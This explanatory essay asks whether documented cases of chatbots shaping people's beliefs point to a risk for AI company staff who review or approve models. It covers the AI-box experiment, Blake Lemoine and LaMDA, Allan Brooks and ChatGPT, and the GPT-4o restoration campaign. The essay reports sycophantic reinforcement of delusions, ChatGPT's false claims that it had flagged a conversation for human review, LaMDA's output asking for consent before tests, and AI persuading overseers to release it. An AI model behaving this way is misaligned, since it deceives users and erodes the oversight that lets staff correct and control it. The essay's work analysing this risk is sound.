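# What cases of people persuaded by chatbots imply for the staff of AI companies

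## The AI-box experiment, company staff and the argument that links them

Chatbots have changed what some of their users believe, and some of those users have then acted to their own detriment. Some employees of AI companies work with the same technology for much of the day, often in versions that nobody outside the company has used. Some of these employees decide what a model is allowed to access and whether the company releases it. If long conversations with a chatbot can shift the beliefs of a member of the public, they might also shift an employee's, and an employee who wrongly approved a model's access or release could do far more harm than a member of the public with a mistaken belief.

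Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on the dangers of AI, turned this worry into a game in 2002, before these chatbots existed.

### The AI-box experiment

People who discussed dangerous AI at that time often proposed sealing it in isolated hardware, with one channel to its programmers, until the programmers were satisfied that it was safe. Yudkowsky thought the programmers were the weak point because an AI much cleverer than a human would talk one of them into letting it out. Others replied that nothing an AI said could change their minds once they were made up, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

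In the AI-box experiment, two people talk by text for at least two hours. One plays a confined AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including arguing, flatly refusing or dropping out of character, but must stay in the conversation, and wins if the time runs out. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or other real inducements. The release has to be voluntary, so a gatekeeper who types the words of release by accident or through a trick has not lost. The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or consulting friends.

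Yudkowsky played the AI in five games and was let out in three. The first two were against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. Both let him out, though Russell would have received ten dollars for holding out and McFadzean twenty. They had agreed only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules after the second game. People later offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars, and he played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

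Others have played the game since. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), Datawitch, a software engineer who had thought it impossible to lose to another human, describes playing against a housemate called Ra with no money at stake and giving in after about four hours.

Nobody else knows how Ra did it, because neither player may reveal anything beyond the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason for this rule was that readers of a transcript would decide they would have seen through that particular argument, and would learn nothing about the arguments that would have fooled them. Datawitch adds that the players said things they would not want online, and that an audience would have changed the conversation. These are fair reasons, but the secrecy has a serious drawback, which is that an outsider cannot tell whether a gatekeeper lost the argument, took a bribe,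 or opened the gate to make other people take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky's two losses are weak evidence against collusion, since a player who fixed results would be unlikely to arrange his own defeat when the stakes were highest. One reader of Datawitch's account suggested having a trusted third party read each log and report only whether anything of that sort had happened.

Even with full transcripts, the game would be a poor guide to AI. Yudkowsky himself called the results anecdotal. Nobody keeps a register of games, and another of Datawitch's readers, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered how many such unsurprising wins go unreported. The gatekeeper also knows that nothing dangerous is in the box, so someone who would never release a hazardous machine might well type the three words that release this one to end an exhausting evening. Real stakes could make release more tempting as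 well as less, because a real AI could offer real benefits. The persuader is also human, so a release shows that one person can talk another into something the other had sworn not to do. Applying that result to AI requires the assumption that a far more capable AI would do at least as well, which is plausible but gives no information about any existing system.

Defenders of the game argue that the AI player need not win often for the result to matter, because a barrier against catastrophe is a bad one if it fails one time in a hundred. They are right that such a barrier is bad, but their argument assumes that failures in the game carry over to real barriers, which sceptics dispute. The game does support the narrower claim that some people who felt certain nobody could persuade them were wrong.

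### What a recorded case adds

Recorded cases in which real people changed their beliefs or conduct after talking with a chatbot look like better evidence than the AI-box experiment. The persuader, if there was one, was a machine. The people were not playing a game, and they lived with the consequences. No secrecy rule applies, so others can read the conversations if the logs survive. At least one case involved an insider, meaning a person with authorised access to a company's systems. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, declared the company's chatbot LaMDA sentient in 2022.

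A case of someone being persuaded by a chatbot does not test a gatekeeper the way the AI-box game does. In the game, both players know which act counts as release, and the gatekeeper has decided in advance not to do it. A chatbot user has made no such decision and usually isn't guarding anything, so a change in the user's beliefs does not mean that a defence failed.

The chatbot also has no stated aim, whereas the AI player works towards a single goal for two hours. In a chatbot case, the new belief may have started with the user and grown because the model kept agreeing. That the user came to hold a strange belief does not show that anything was steering them towards it.

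Yudkowsky's losses are recorded alongside his wins, but nobody counts the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an odd idea and the user ignored it. The same number of cases could come from a tiny risk to a vast number of users or a serious risk to a few. The cases can show that chatbots sometimes persuade people, but they can't on their own show how often this would happen to someone who was on guard.

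### Who stands in the gatekeeper's place

No AI company has a gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's sense. The leading companies do not keep their finished models in sealed boxes, and different employees make many smaller decisions instead of the single one in the game.

Engineers make the most frequent of these decisions. OpenAI's employees can give the company's internal models, many of them unreleased, access to the internet, the messaging tool Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At Anthropic, engineers mostly direct and review code written by the company's model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are merged, so humans are no longer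 the only check.

Red-teamers test a model by trying to bring out harmful behaviour, sometimes by talking with it at length and provoking it. They seldom make decisions themselves, but decision-makers rely on their reports. Reviewers check what a model has produced or done and can approve, reject or report it. Some of them deal with behaviour that software has already flagged. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that OpenAI's automated monitors alert human responders, who investigate and can intervene.

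Managers come closest to the gatekeeper in the game, because they decide whether to release a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model at OpenAI goes from research to use by employees and then to the public, and needs a safety review before each new stage. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for the most serious risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its risk decisions. The company does sometimes withhold models. In July 2026, it paused its employees' access to one model after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).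 That autumn, it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Another group now works near the gatekeepers without being gatekeepers themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Their access is narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack.

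Anthropic has published the most about how much its staff work with its models. In its filing for a stock-market listing, it reported 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and said Claude had written over 90% of that month's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The company did not define a contribution or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports two more figures from an amended version of the filing. At the prices customers pay, staff use of Claude has been worth more than the monthly payroll, excluding stock, since April 2026, and its value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

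Those figures measure machine work, and much of the growth probably comes from agents that run unattended for hours. There is less evidence on how much time staff spend interacting with AI, and it is older. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most felt they could fully hand over only a fifth of their work or less, so the rest of their use involved supervision and checking. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that their output was about four times higher with Mythos Preview, a model that staff had before the public did, than without any AI. As a rough outside comparison, Anthropic says users of its coding tool Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. None of these figures separates conversations about ideas from instructions to fix a bug.

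### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and over-reliance

An employee can come to approve something bad in several ways, and writers on the subject classify them differently. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) uses "persuasion" for a loose family of abilities and explicitly includes deception.

Persuasion, in this wide sense, is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, fairly or unfairly. For example, an engineer plans to reject a code change because it looks slow, but the model points to test results the engineer had overlooked, and the engineer approves it. Nothing has gone wrong in this case, since employees who couldn't change their minds in this way would be useless as reviewers.

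Manipulation is the part of persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Suppose the model had reported a successful test it never ran, and the engineer had approved the change because of that report. The two conversations might look much alike to the engineer.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user and to flatter them. For example, a manager might draft a memo in favour of release and ask the model to criticise it. If the model praises the reasoning and doesn't mention a gap in it, the manager may go into the meeting more confident than before. This can happen even if the model has no goal of being released, or no goals at all.

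Over-reliance is accepting a system's output without adequate checking, and it can happen without any attempt to persuade. For example, a reviewer with forty changes in the queue might approve the last thirty unread because the previous few hundred were fine. Over-reliance is also hard to detect from outside. Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it at a steadily falling rate for a year, and Anthropic attributes this to better code. But the company counts a session as a success when another copy of Claude judges that the task was done without needing corrections, and an engineer who had stopped looking for errors would also make fewer corrections.

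### The argument in five premises

One of the readers who commented on Datawitch's game had already made the link to company staff. Screening a model before release involves a human who reads its output and decides that it is fit for contact with the world. Many employees of the leading companies, this reader thought, would describe themselves as people whom nobody could persuade to approve a model wrongly, and they were overconfident. That argument rested on the game. With the recorded cases in its place, the argument runs as follows:

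1. Chatbots have changed people's beliefs and led some of them to costly acts.
2. Some of these people understood the technology.
3. The staff of AI companies have longer contact with more capable models.
4. Neither the way companies select their staff nor the way they train them removes the weakness.
5. A persuaded employee can make or sway a decision that matters.

Therefore AI companies should guard against the persuasion of their own staff.

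Only the first two premises are about the cases. The second answers the objection that chatbots mislead only people who don't know what a chatbot is. The third extends the argument from the public to company staff, and its strength depends largely on what kind of contact is meant, since hours of code review may have little in common with the conversations in the cases. Someone could accept these three premises and still reject the fourth, on the grounds that people who study these systems for a living resist them better than the rest of us.

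The fifth connects belief to harm. An engineer who privately concludes that a model is conscious but does the job exactly as before has caused no harm. The words "or sway" matter because a red-teamer with no say over release can still soften a report that others depend on. How much damage one persuaded employee can do depends on how many colleagues must also agree, and on whether they have been talking to the same model.

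The argument rests on much weaker assumptions than Yudkowsky's did. The AI doesn't have to be superhumanly intelligent or want to get out, since a model that merely flatters people could be enough. The conclusion is also weaker, because it calls for precautions without predicting that someone will let the AI out. A precaution is justified if the chance of a bad approval is large enough to outweigh the burden it imposes. For measures such as rotating reviewers or limiting private conversations with a model, that burden falls on the same people whose work with the models the companies are trying to speed up.

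## The recorded cases and which of them involved insiders

The argument's first two premises, about people whom chatbots led into harmful acts and how well some of them understood the technology, depend on records that vary greatly in reliability. A transcript is the best kind of record because readers can check who raised an idea and how the chatbot responded, although it doesn't show what the person was thinking. In a first-person account, people explain their thinking, but from memory and often while defending the decision. Press reports mostly repeat such accounts and add some errors. A rumour has no identifiable witness to question.

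### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine came closer to a gatekeeper's position than anyone else in the public record. He worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and had reportedly been with its parent company, Alphabet, for seven years. In autumn 2021, according to BigDATAwire (2022), he began testing LaMDA, Google's unreleased conversational language model, for hate speech. Part of the job was to check whether its answers showed prejudice against particular religions.

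The religious questions took Lemoine beyond his assignment. He told NPR, in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), that he kept talking to LaMDA "for my own personal edification", and that one day it produced a reply stating that it had a soul. Lemoine, who also describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, felt he was in no position to tell God where souls could be put. ABC7 reported that he exchanged thousands of messages with the system in all.

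Lemoine had studied cognitive science and spent years as a beta tester for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's lab, according to an interview with him in *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (Ruggiero, 2023). In those years he tested one chatbot after another for signs of a mind and always concluded that there was none. He also knew that someone who goes looking for a mind may see what he wants to see. So, by his own account, he spent months on experiments that might have shown that LaMDA's emotional language was play-acting, that it had no coherent personality, or that it could not reason, but none of them changed his mind.

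These experiments were poor evidence of sentience. Engineers had built LaMDA to hold a fluent, coherent conversation, and it had learned from the writing of people who do have feelings, so it could be expected to pass a test of conversation whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine also emphasized that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted (Cabral, 2022, *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine who claimed AI chatbot has become sentient*), but that is poor evidence for the same reason.

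His account of how he reached the belief also changed. Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022) reported that he had concluded LaMDA was a person "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist". A year later he told Ruggiero that he had reached the same conclusion by trying to refute it scientifically. Both accounts could be true if he ran the experiments after he was convinced, but then he was testing a belief he had reason to protect.

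The transcript that made Lemoine famous dates from March 2022, some months into the conversations, so it does not establish how the belief began. In the transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he and an unnamed collaborator at Google interview the model for an audience of their colleagues. According to the introduction, nobody can yet answer the title's question definitively. But in one of his first prompts, Lemoine assumes that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA's reply is yes. Lemoine later told Ruggiero that he had not asked leading questions, which is hard to reconcile with this prompt.

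Lemoine did wonder aloud whether he was projecting, and he asked LaMDA why it described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise. In the same interview, it also listed time with friends and family among its pleasures. So Lemoine had clear evidence, some of which he had pointed out himself, that the model would make up an inner life to suit the conversation, but he did not change his conclusion. Later, when the replies turned to a fear of being used, he told the model that the purpose of the interview was "to convince more engineers that you are a person", and then promised to do everything he could to see that others treated it well.

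Readers can't check all of this word for word because Lemoine joined several sessions together and edited some of his prompts. The version in e-flux (2022) marks the edited prompts, which include the one about wanting colleagues to know.

Lemoine took his findings to a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas. Lemoine said Agüera y Arcas interpreted the data slightly differently but did not refute him. *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) reports that, according to Google, two senior figures reviewed the evidence and rejected it. Lemoine also told NPR that one vice president had laughed at him for talking about souls.

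Lemoine then went outside the company, and accounts of what he did there conflict. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as Google's unethical treatment of the system. Lemoine denied hiring the lawyer. According to *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), he said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, that he had invited one to his house, and that LaMDA had "retained" the man after a conversation, with Lemoine "just the catalyst". He also said Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began to make filings, which Google denied. The lawyer gave almost no interviews, and by late June Lemoine had not spoken to him for weeks. In both versions, a Google employee put an outsider in touch with an unreleased system, and by his own account he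 was acting on a request in the system's output.

Google placed Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022 for breaching its confidentiality policy, according to SiliconANGLE (2022), and he said he hoped to keep his job. The Washington Post reported that before he lost access, he sent a message titled "LaMDA is sentient" to a mailing list of about 200 colleagues, asking them to take good care of it while he was away. Prater says the leave followed the publication of the transcripts, but Bloomberg reports that Lemoine went public after his suspension. The dates support Bloomberg's account, since the Post published its profile of him on 11 June.

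Google fired Lemoine on 22 July, and he announced it on a podcast within hours (Kantrowitz, 2022, *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*). Google called his claims "wholly unfounded", said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, and said it had fired him for breaching its employment and data security policies. He had not changed his mind, and the following year he told Ruggiero that getting fired had been a risk worth taking.

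### Was Lemoine a gatekeeper who was persuaded?

Lemoine could report that LaMDA was biased, and others might have acted on the report, but Google did not need his approval to release LaMDA or give it new permissions. He told NPR that he had never had access to the parts of the system that would show what was going on when it was supposedly meditating. LaMDA stayed inside Google throughout, and the practical effect of his campaign was that he, its strongest advocate, lost access to it.

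Lemoine said LaMDA wanted respect, a say in its own development, feedback at the end of each conversation, and to be asked for consent before experiments. He did not want it released, either. Most of these wishes look harmless, but if engineers had needed the model's consent to test it, its output could have blocked any test. Lemoine asked for this change in good faith, and nobody in a position to grant it agreed.

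It is harder to say whether LaMDA persuaded Lemoine. He had spent years concluding that chatbots had no minds and changed his view after talking to this one, which suggests that it did. But he had been looking for a mind all that time, and his questions often assumed that LaMDA had one. Google's explanation was that LaMDA tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions, which is sycophancy and fits the transcript well. On this reading, Lemoine mostly led the conversation and the model added agreement, detail and emotional force, though the effect on him was just as large.

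Google also pointed out that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. This shows that LaMDA did not generally convince its testers. It shows less about how many wondered whether the claims were true, because few of them probably talked to it for as long as Lemoine did, and how Google treated him gave the others little reason to speak up. His collaborator on the interview had at least been willing to help present LaMDA's case to colleagues.

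LaMDA probably contributed less to what Lemoine did about his belief than to the belief itself. Before he joined Google, Lemoine had gone to military prison as a conscientious objector to the war in Iraq, and when Ruggiero suggested that the two episodes were similar, he agreed. He also had grievances that did not depend on whether LaMDA had feelings. In Mind Matters' *Blake Lemoine Bingecast* (2024), he complained that companies develop their most advanced systems in secret and tell the public only once the publicity and the laws they want are in place. An employee who shared his belief but was less willing to suffer for it might have done nothing.

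In 2023 Lemoine remarked that a language model on its own could act only by trying to convince people to act on its behalf. He was arguing for more worry about the tools that developers were attaching to models. In his own case, however, persuasion had been enough to bring in a lawyer, and had helped lead him to go to a member of Congress and the press.

### An engineer who fell for a chatbot character

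In January 2023, a software engineer described falling in love with a chatbot in a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic. *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presents the post as a cautionary tale and points out that it predates GPT-4. The engineer had worked in the industry for more than ten years, ran a small startup, and had followed AI safety for several years. He knew how language models work and had thought Lemoine "completely bonkers".

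The contact lasted only several days, but he chatted for hours at a time. On a public site for chatbot characters, he wrote a one-line description of a romantic companion that was also an advanced AI. He expected an amusing toy, but found himself in long conversations about philosophy, with jokes that he thought were better than most people's. He understood how the program worked, but this didn't protect him, because he found an argument that made that knowledge seem irrelevant. He reasoned that the character was distinct from the program, just as a human personality is distinct from the neurons that produce it, so either the character and the human personality were both real or neither was. When they discussed whether it was ethical to keep the character confined, he felt that he was in the wrong.

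He had no access to the model and told the character so. Instead he planned to study language models seriously, train one on their exported conversations so that the character would have a memory, and perhaps one day put the character in charge of a far more powerful system. For a while he thought this last idea might contribute to AI safety. He carried out none of these plans. He stopped being captivated when he restarted the conversation with the same character description and the chatbot this time produced text about manipulating people and establishing AI supremacy. He later discussed the attachment with the chatbot itself, which generated sensible warnings against it, and a friend encouraged him to publish the story.

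The engineer was depressed at the time and had just come out of a relationship. He asked readers not to make too much of this, but it is relevant, because loneliness is a more ordinary explanation for the attachment than any special power in the model. One reader thought he had steered around the chatbot's contradictions, as a person does on a date, and another replied that this was the point, since he had chosen to suspend disbelief. A third tried the same description on ChatGPT and got dull results. After some pressing, the engineer went back and posted a sample conversation, so readers can judge the general level of the exchanges, but not the ones that affected him.

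His case is therefore a first-person account with a partial transcript from after the event. He wrote that he might have been helpless to resist letting a real AI out of its box. That is a guess about himself, and the AI-box game shows that people make such guesses badly, though in the game they usually overestimate their ability to resist. He can report with some authority that he understood the technology, had read about the danger and had laughed at someone else for succumbing to it, and that he still came to hold views he later found absurd.

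### An OpenAI investor's posts

Geoff Lewis was an investor in OpenAI but had no known role in running an AI company. He is the managing partner of Bedrock, a venture capital firm that, by his account, had invested in every OpenAI financing round since spring 2021. In November 2024 he described OpenAI as the largest position across two of Bedrock's main funds.

On 15 July 2025 Lewis posted a video claiming that a hidden "non-governmental system" had targeted him for eight years, harmed more than 7,000 people and ended twelve lives. He also posted screenshots of long ChatGPT replies that seemed to confirm this. Wilkins notes in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis* that the replies closely resemble the SCP Foundation, an online collection of horror stories written as classified files. ChatGPT had probably learned from those stories, and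 Lewis's prompts, which asked for things like a "logged containment entry", were written in much the same style.

The posts alarmed people who knew him or his work. *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes a software engineer who urged Lewis's friends and family to check on him. But the investor and podcaster Jason Calacanis could not tell whether Lewis was ill or doing performance art. Lewis did not answer Wilkins's questions, and nobody outside his circle can diagnose him from a video.

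Even if the posts were sincere, the chatbot's role in them is unclear. Lewis wrote that he had mapped the system over years and that GPT had "recognized" the pattern over months, which would mean he held the belief well before the chatbot confirmed it. Tangermann reported in *It Doesn't Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre Conspiratorial Rabbit Holes* that ChatGPT would lead users into conspiracy theories with little prompting. That makes it more likely that the chatbot contributed to Lewis's belief, but doesn't show that it did.

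Lewis's case is weak evidence for the second premise. The posts suggest, as some of his peers concluded, that success and familiarity with the industry protect nobody. But investing in a company does not require knowing how its models work, and the reports don't show how much Lewis knew. There is no report that he tried to influence any decision at OpenAI, or of how the episode ended.

### Allan Brooks and the former insider who read his transcript

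Allan Brooks had no connection with the AI industry, but his case is the best documented. He was a 47-year-old small-business owner in Toronto with no psychiatric history. In 2025, over 300 hours and more than a million words of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered an enormously powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the delusion lasted about three weeks. If most of the conversation fell within those weeks, Brooks talked to ChatGPT for roughly fourteen hours a day.

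Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, but he was asking the same chatbot that had made the claim. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who discuss the case from a psychiatric point of view, count more than fifty occasions on which it reassured him. A different chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing it. He then reported the episode to OpenAI, repeatedly and in detail, and received mostly generic replies, some of them about personalisation settings.

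Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, much of it on safety, studied the chats in full. He found that after Brooks had seen through the delusion, ChatGPT repeatedly generated false assurances that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI for human review as a serious incident. It had no means of doing so. Adler knew how these systems worked and believed that ChatGPT lacked this ability, but the text was so insistent that he began to wonder whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He wrote to the company to ask, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

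This episode is easy to overstate. Adler doubted only one fact, and his doubt was reasonable, because he had left the company months earlier and it changes its products all the time. He also asked someone outside the conversation who was in a position to know, which Brooks had not done for a long time. Still, Adler's expertise did not let him tell from the text alone whether a statement was true, even though he was only reading the conversation and was reading it because he already knew it had gone wrong.

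Adler's reading also matters because he was an outsider who could read the whole conversation. Companies hold most of the evidence about harmful conversations, and Adler has warned, in a passage that Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes, that they are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. In Brooks's case, unlike Lemoine's, it is therefore possible to see the chatbot pressing a false belief on someone who kept asking whether it was true.

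### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users had grown attached to. Users protested in large numbers, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. Users protested again, under tags such as #keep4o, when the company began to route some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a newer model.

These users were not gatekeepers, yet theirs is the only case here in which a model regained something it had lost. Some people who worry about AI risk have described it as the first time a model resisted being shut down outside an experiment. Others object that this conflates two accounts. In one, a model pursues its own survival across many conversations. In the other, OpenAI tuned a model to please people, and the people it pleased complained when it was removed. Hardly anyone seems to fully believe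 the first account when pressed.

A more interesting position between the two is that a sycophantic model encourages whatever its user wants, including a campaign to bring the model back. Several observers thought they recognised GPT-4o's prose style in the protests, but they didn't substantiate this when another observer asked for examples. Even if they were right, a user upset about losing a chatbot will naturally ask it to help write the complaint. The style would show that GPT-4o drafted the text, but not whether the model or the user first suggested protesting.

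Many of the protesters may also have had good reason to object. Some had found GPT-4o warmer and more attentive than its replacement, and a customer can object to losing a helpful product without being deluded. The public posts are evidence that users campaigned and that OpenAI gave in, but not that GPT-4o persuaded anyone of anything.

OpenAI's managers, who did make the decision, were responding to customers, not to a model. Still, the episode shows a way of influencing a gatekeeper that the AI-box experiment leaves out. A company that gives in to such campaigns will tend to keep running the models that users become most attached to, even if those models don't aim for this and never talk to the person who decides.

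### Two rumours, and whether a rumour counts

In 2025 an AI safety researcher reported a rumour online that a high-ranking person "somewhere" had developed AI psychosis, a loose term for delusions that grow in conversation with a chatbot. The person supposedly still had their job, and colleagues had kept quiet to avoid a scandal. The researcher thought someone should leak the story properly. If the rumour is true, this would be closer to a case of a persuaded gatekeeper than Lemoine's was.

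The post did not name the person, their employer or the chatbot, or describe any belief or decision. It also did not state that the person worked at an AI company, though some people who replied assumed this, and one wrote that the person worked on safety. The rumour gained these details within a single discussion, and nobody who added them claimed to know they were true.

The researcher had argued that the rumour was "strikingly plausible and worrying" even if it was false, which started a dispute. One side saw this as a familiar excuse used by people who have spread a false story, who then say that something like it is probably true. The other side replied that nobody had shown this story to be false, and that weak evidence for a claim is not the same as strong evidence against it. One participant compared the situation to hearing that a neighbour has been sneaking into your house at night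 when the lock on your front door is broken. Even if the story turns out to be untrue, you may still sensibly decide to fix the lock.

The comparison counts against treating the rumour as evidence. The lock needs fixing because it is broken, and it was broken before anyone mentioned the neighbour. A rumour is evidence only to the extent that people would be more likely to pass it on if it were true than if it were false, and people readily repeat plausible stories either way. Suppose, for illustration, that such a story has a 10% chance of being true before you hear it, and that you would have a 60% chance of hearing it if it were true and a 40% chance if it were false. Hearing it should raise your estimate from 10% to about 14%. A rumour can draw attention to a weakness, but it can't be counted as a case of someone exploiting it.

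The rumour that some Anthropic engineers "worship" Claude has even less evidence behind it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) took it in September from a column by Sean Thomas in The Spectator, and Thomas took it from talk in Silicon Valley. The article calls the reports unverified. It identifies no engineer and describes no act of worship, so "worship" could mean anything from religious devotion to a joke about colleagues who like the product too much. Thomas remarked that the story, if true, fits an old science-fiction prediction that people would fall in love with a superintelligence and then worship it. That may help explain why people repeat the story.

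### What the cases do for the first two premises

Neither rumour qualifies as a case, so the table leaves them out.

| Case | Knowledge of AI and access | Contact | Belief and what followed | What ended it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake Lemoine, 2021–22 | Google engineer testing an unreleased model; no power over release | Thousands of messages over roughly eight months | Held that LaMDA was a person; brought in a lawyer, went public, lost his job | Google cut off his access and fired him; the belief remained | Edited transcript, his own accounts, press reports |
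| LessWrong engineer, account posted in 2023 | Software engineer who followed AI safety; public product only | Several days | Held that a chatbot character was a person; made plans and dropped them | A restarted conversation | First-person account, later sample transcript |
| Geoff Lewis, 2025 | OpenAI investor; technical knowledge unclear; no known role in its decisions | Months, by his account | Described a hidden system that harms people; alarmed his peers | Unknown | His own posts, press reports |
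| Allan Brooks, 2025 | No special knowledge; public product only | 300 hours | Believed in a world-changing formula; lost about three weeks and was left badly shaken | A second chatbot | Full transcript, which Adler read |
| GPT-4o users, 2025 | Varied; customers | Varied | Wanted the model back and campaigned for it | OpenAI restored it | Public posts; the model's own part is guesswork |

The first premise holds, and Brooks's case alone is nearly enough to establish it. In his transcript, a chatbot repeatedly confirmed a false belief while he kept questioning it. As a result, he lost weeks of his life and trust in his own mind. Lemoine lost his job, partly because of his conversations with LaMDA and partly because of his own history and convictions.

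The second premise also holds, but barely. The argument is more convincing for company staff if some of the people persuaded understood the technology, changed their beliefs and then acted on them to their own detriment. Only Lemoine did all three. The LessWrong engineer understood the technology and changed his mind but didn't act on his new beliefs, and Brooks had no special knowledge. Lemoine's conduct in 2022 is enough to refute the claim that understanding a chatbot makes a person immune, but it doesn't show how much protection understanding gives, which may be a great deal.

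No verified case involves a gatekeeper who approved something because a chatbot had persuaded them. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a case might never become public. The public knows about Lemoine because he broke his employer's rules by speaking out. If a reviewer came to trust a model too much and approved its work without telling anyone, the only record would be inside the company, and it would look like an ordinary approval.

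## How many staff would be affected at known rates

The recorded cases cannot show how many people a company with thousands of employees should expect a chatbot to persuade, whether none, one or fifty. An estimate requires a rate, which is the number of people affected divided by the number who could have been. Several published figures that resemble such rates count illness or signs of illness, and none of them measures how often a chatbot persuades a healthy person.

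### Why a list of cases gives no rate

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, had collected 376 self-reported cases by April 2026. *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer republished by the Pulitzer Center, gives that count and also identifies at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases alleging wrongful death or serious psychiatric harm. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Dividing 376 by 800 million gives a rate of roughly one in two million, which is almost certainly far too low because most people with similar experiences will never have heard of the group.

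The reports also don't show how typical these cases are. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 185 of the group's reports, about half from the affected people and half from relatives, partners or friends. The clinicians found clear signs of delusions in 102, and in half of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the belief. Because everyone who filled in the form did so to report harm, Morrin and colleagues treat the reports as an early warning and don't use them to estimate how common the harm is or to determine whether chatbots caused it.

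About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the true share could be well above that because the form for people reporting on someone else had no question about earlier diagnoses. Of those reports, 9% mentioned one, compared with 55% of reports from people describing themselves.

### People who would have fallen ill anyway

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that usually involves delusions or hallucinations. Some heavy chatbot users will develop it for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and their chat logs will look alarming afterwards. In 2025, one sceptic responded to the rumour about a high-ranking person with AI psychosis by saying that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 400 people have a first psychotic episode every year, and that the rate must be higher in the young, mostly male workforce of an AI company.

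*Incidence and Presentation of First-Episode Psychosis in a Population-Based Sample* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) estimates that 86 in 100,000 people aged 15 to 29 have a first episode of psychosis each year, or about 1 in 1,200. For people aged 30 to 59, the estimate is 46 in 100,000, or about 1 in 2,200. The researchers searched the records of five American health systems, one of them in Northern California, where several AI companies have their offices. They read a sample of the files to weed out wrong diagnoses and people who had been ill before.

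Other studies find lower rates. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled research from many countries and found a rate of 26.6 in 100,000. Part of the difference comes from how researchers find patients. Registers that cover a whole population tend to give higher rates than studies that count people as they arrive at a particular service, and Simon's team also included patients who had seen only a family doctor.

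On these figures, a company of 5,000 people should expect one to four employees to have a first psychotic episode each year, even if none of them ever uses a chatbot. At the international rate, 800 million members of the public would have more than 200,000 first episodes a year, so a few hundred striking cases could easily be people who happened to be using ChatGPT when they fell ill.

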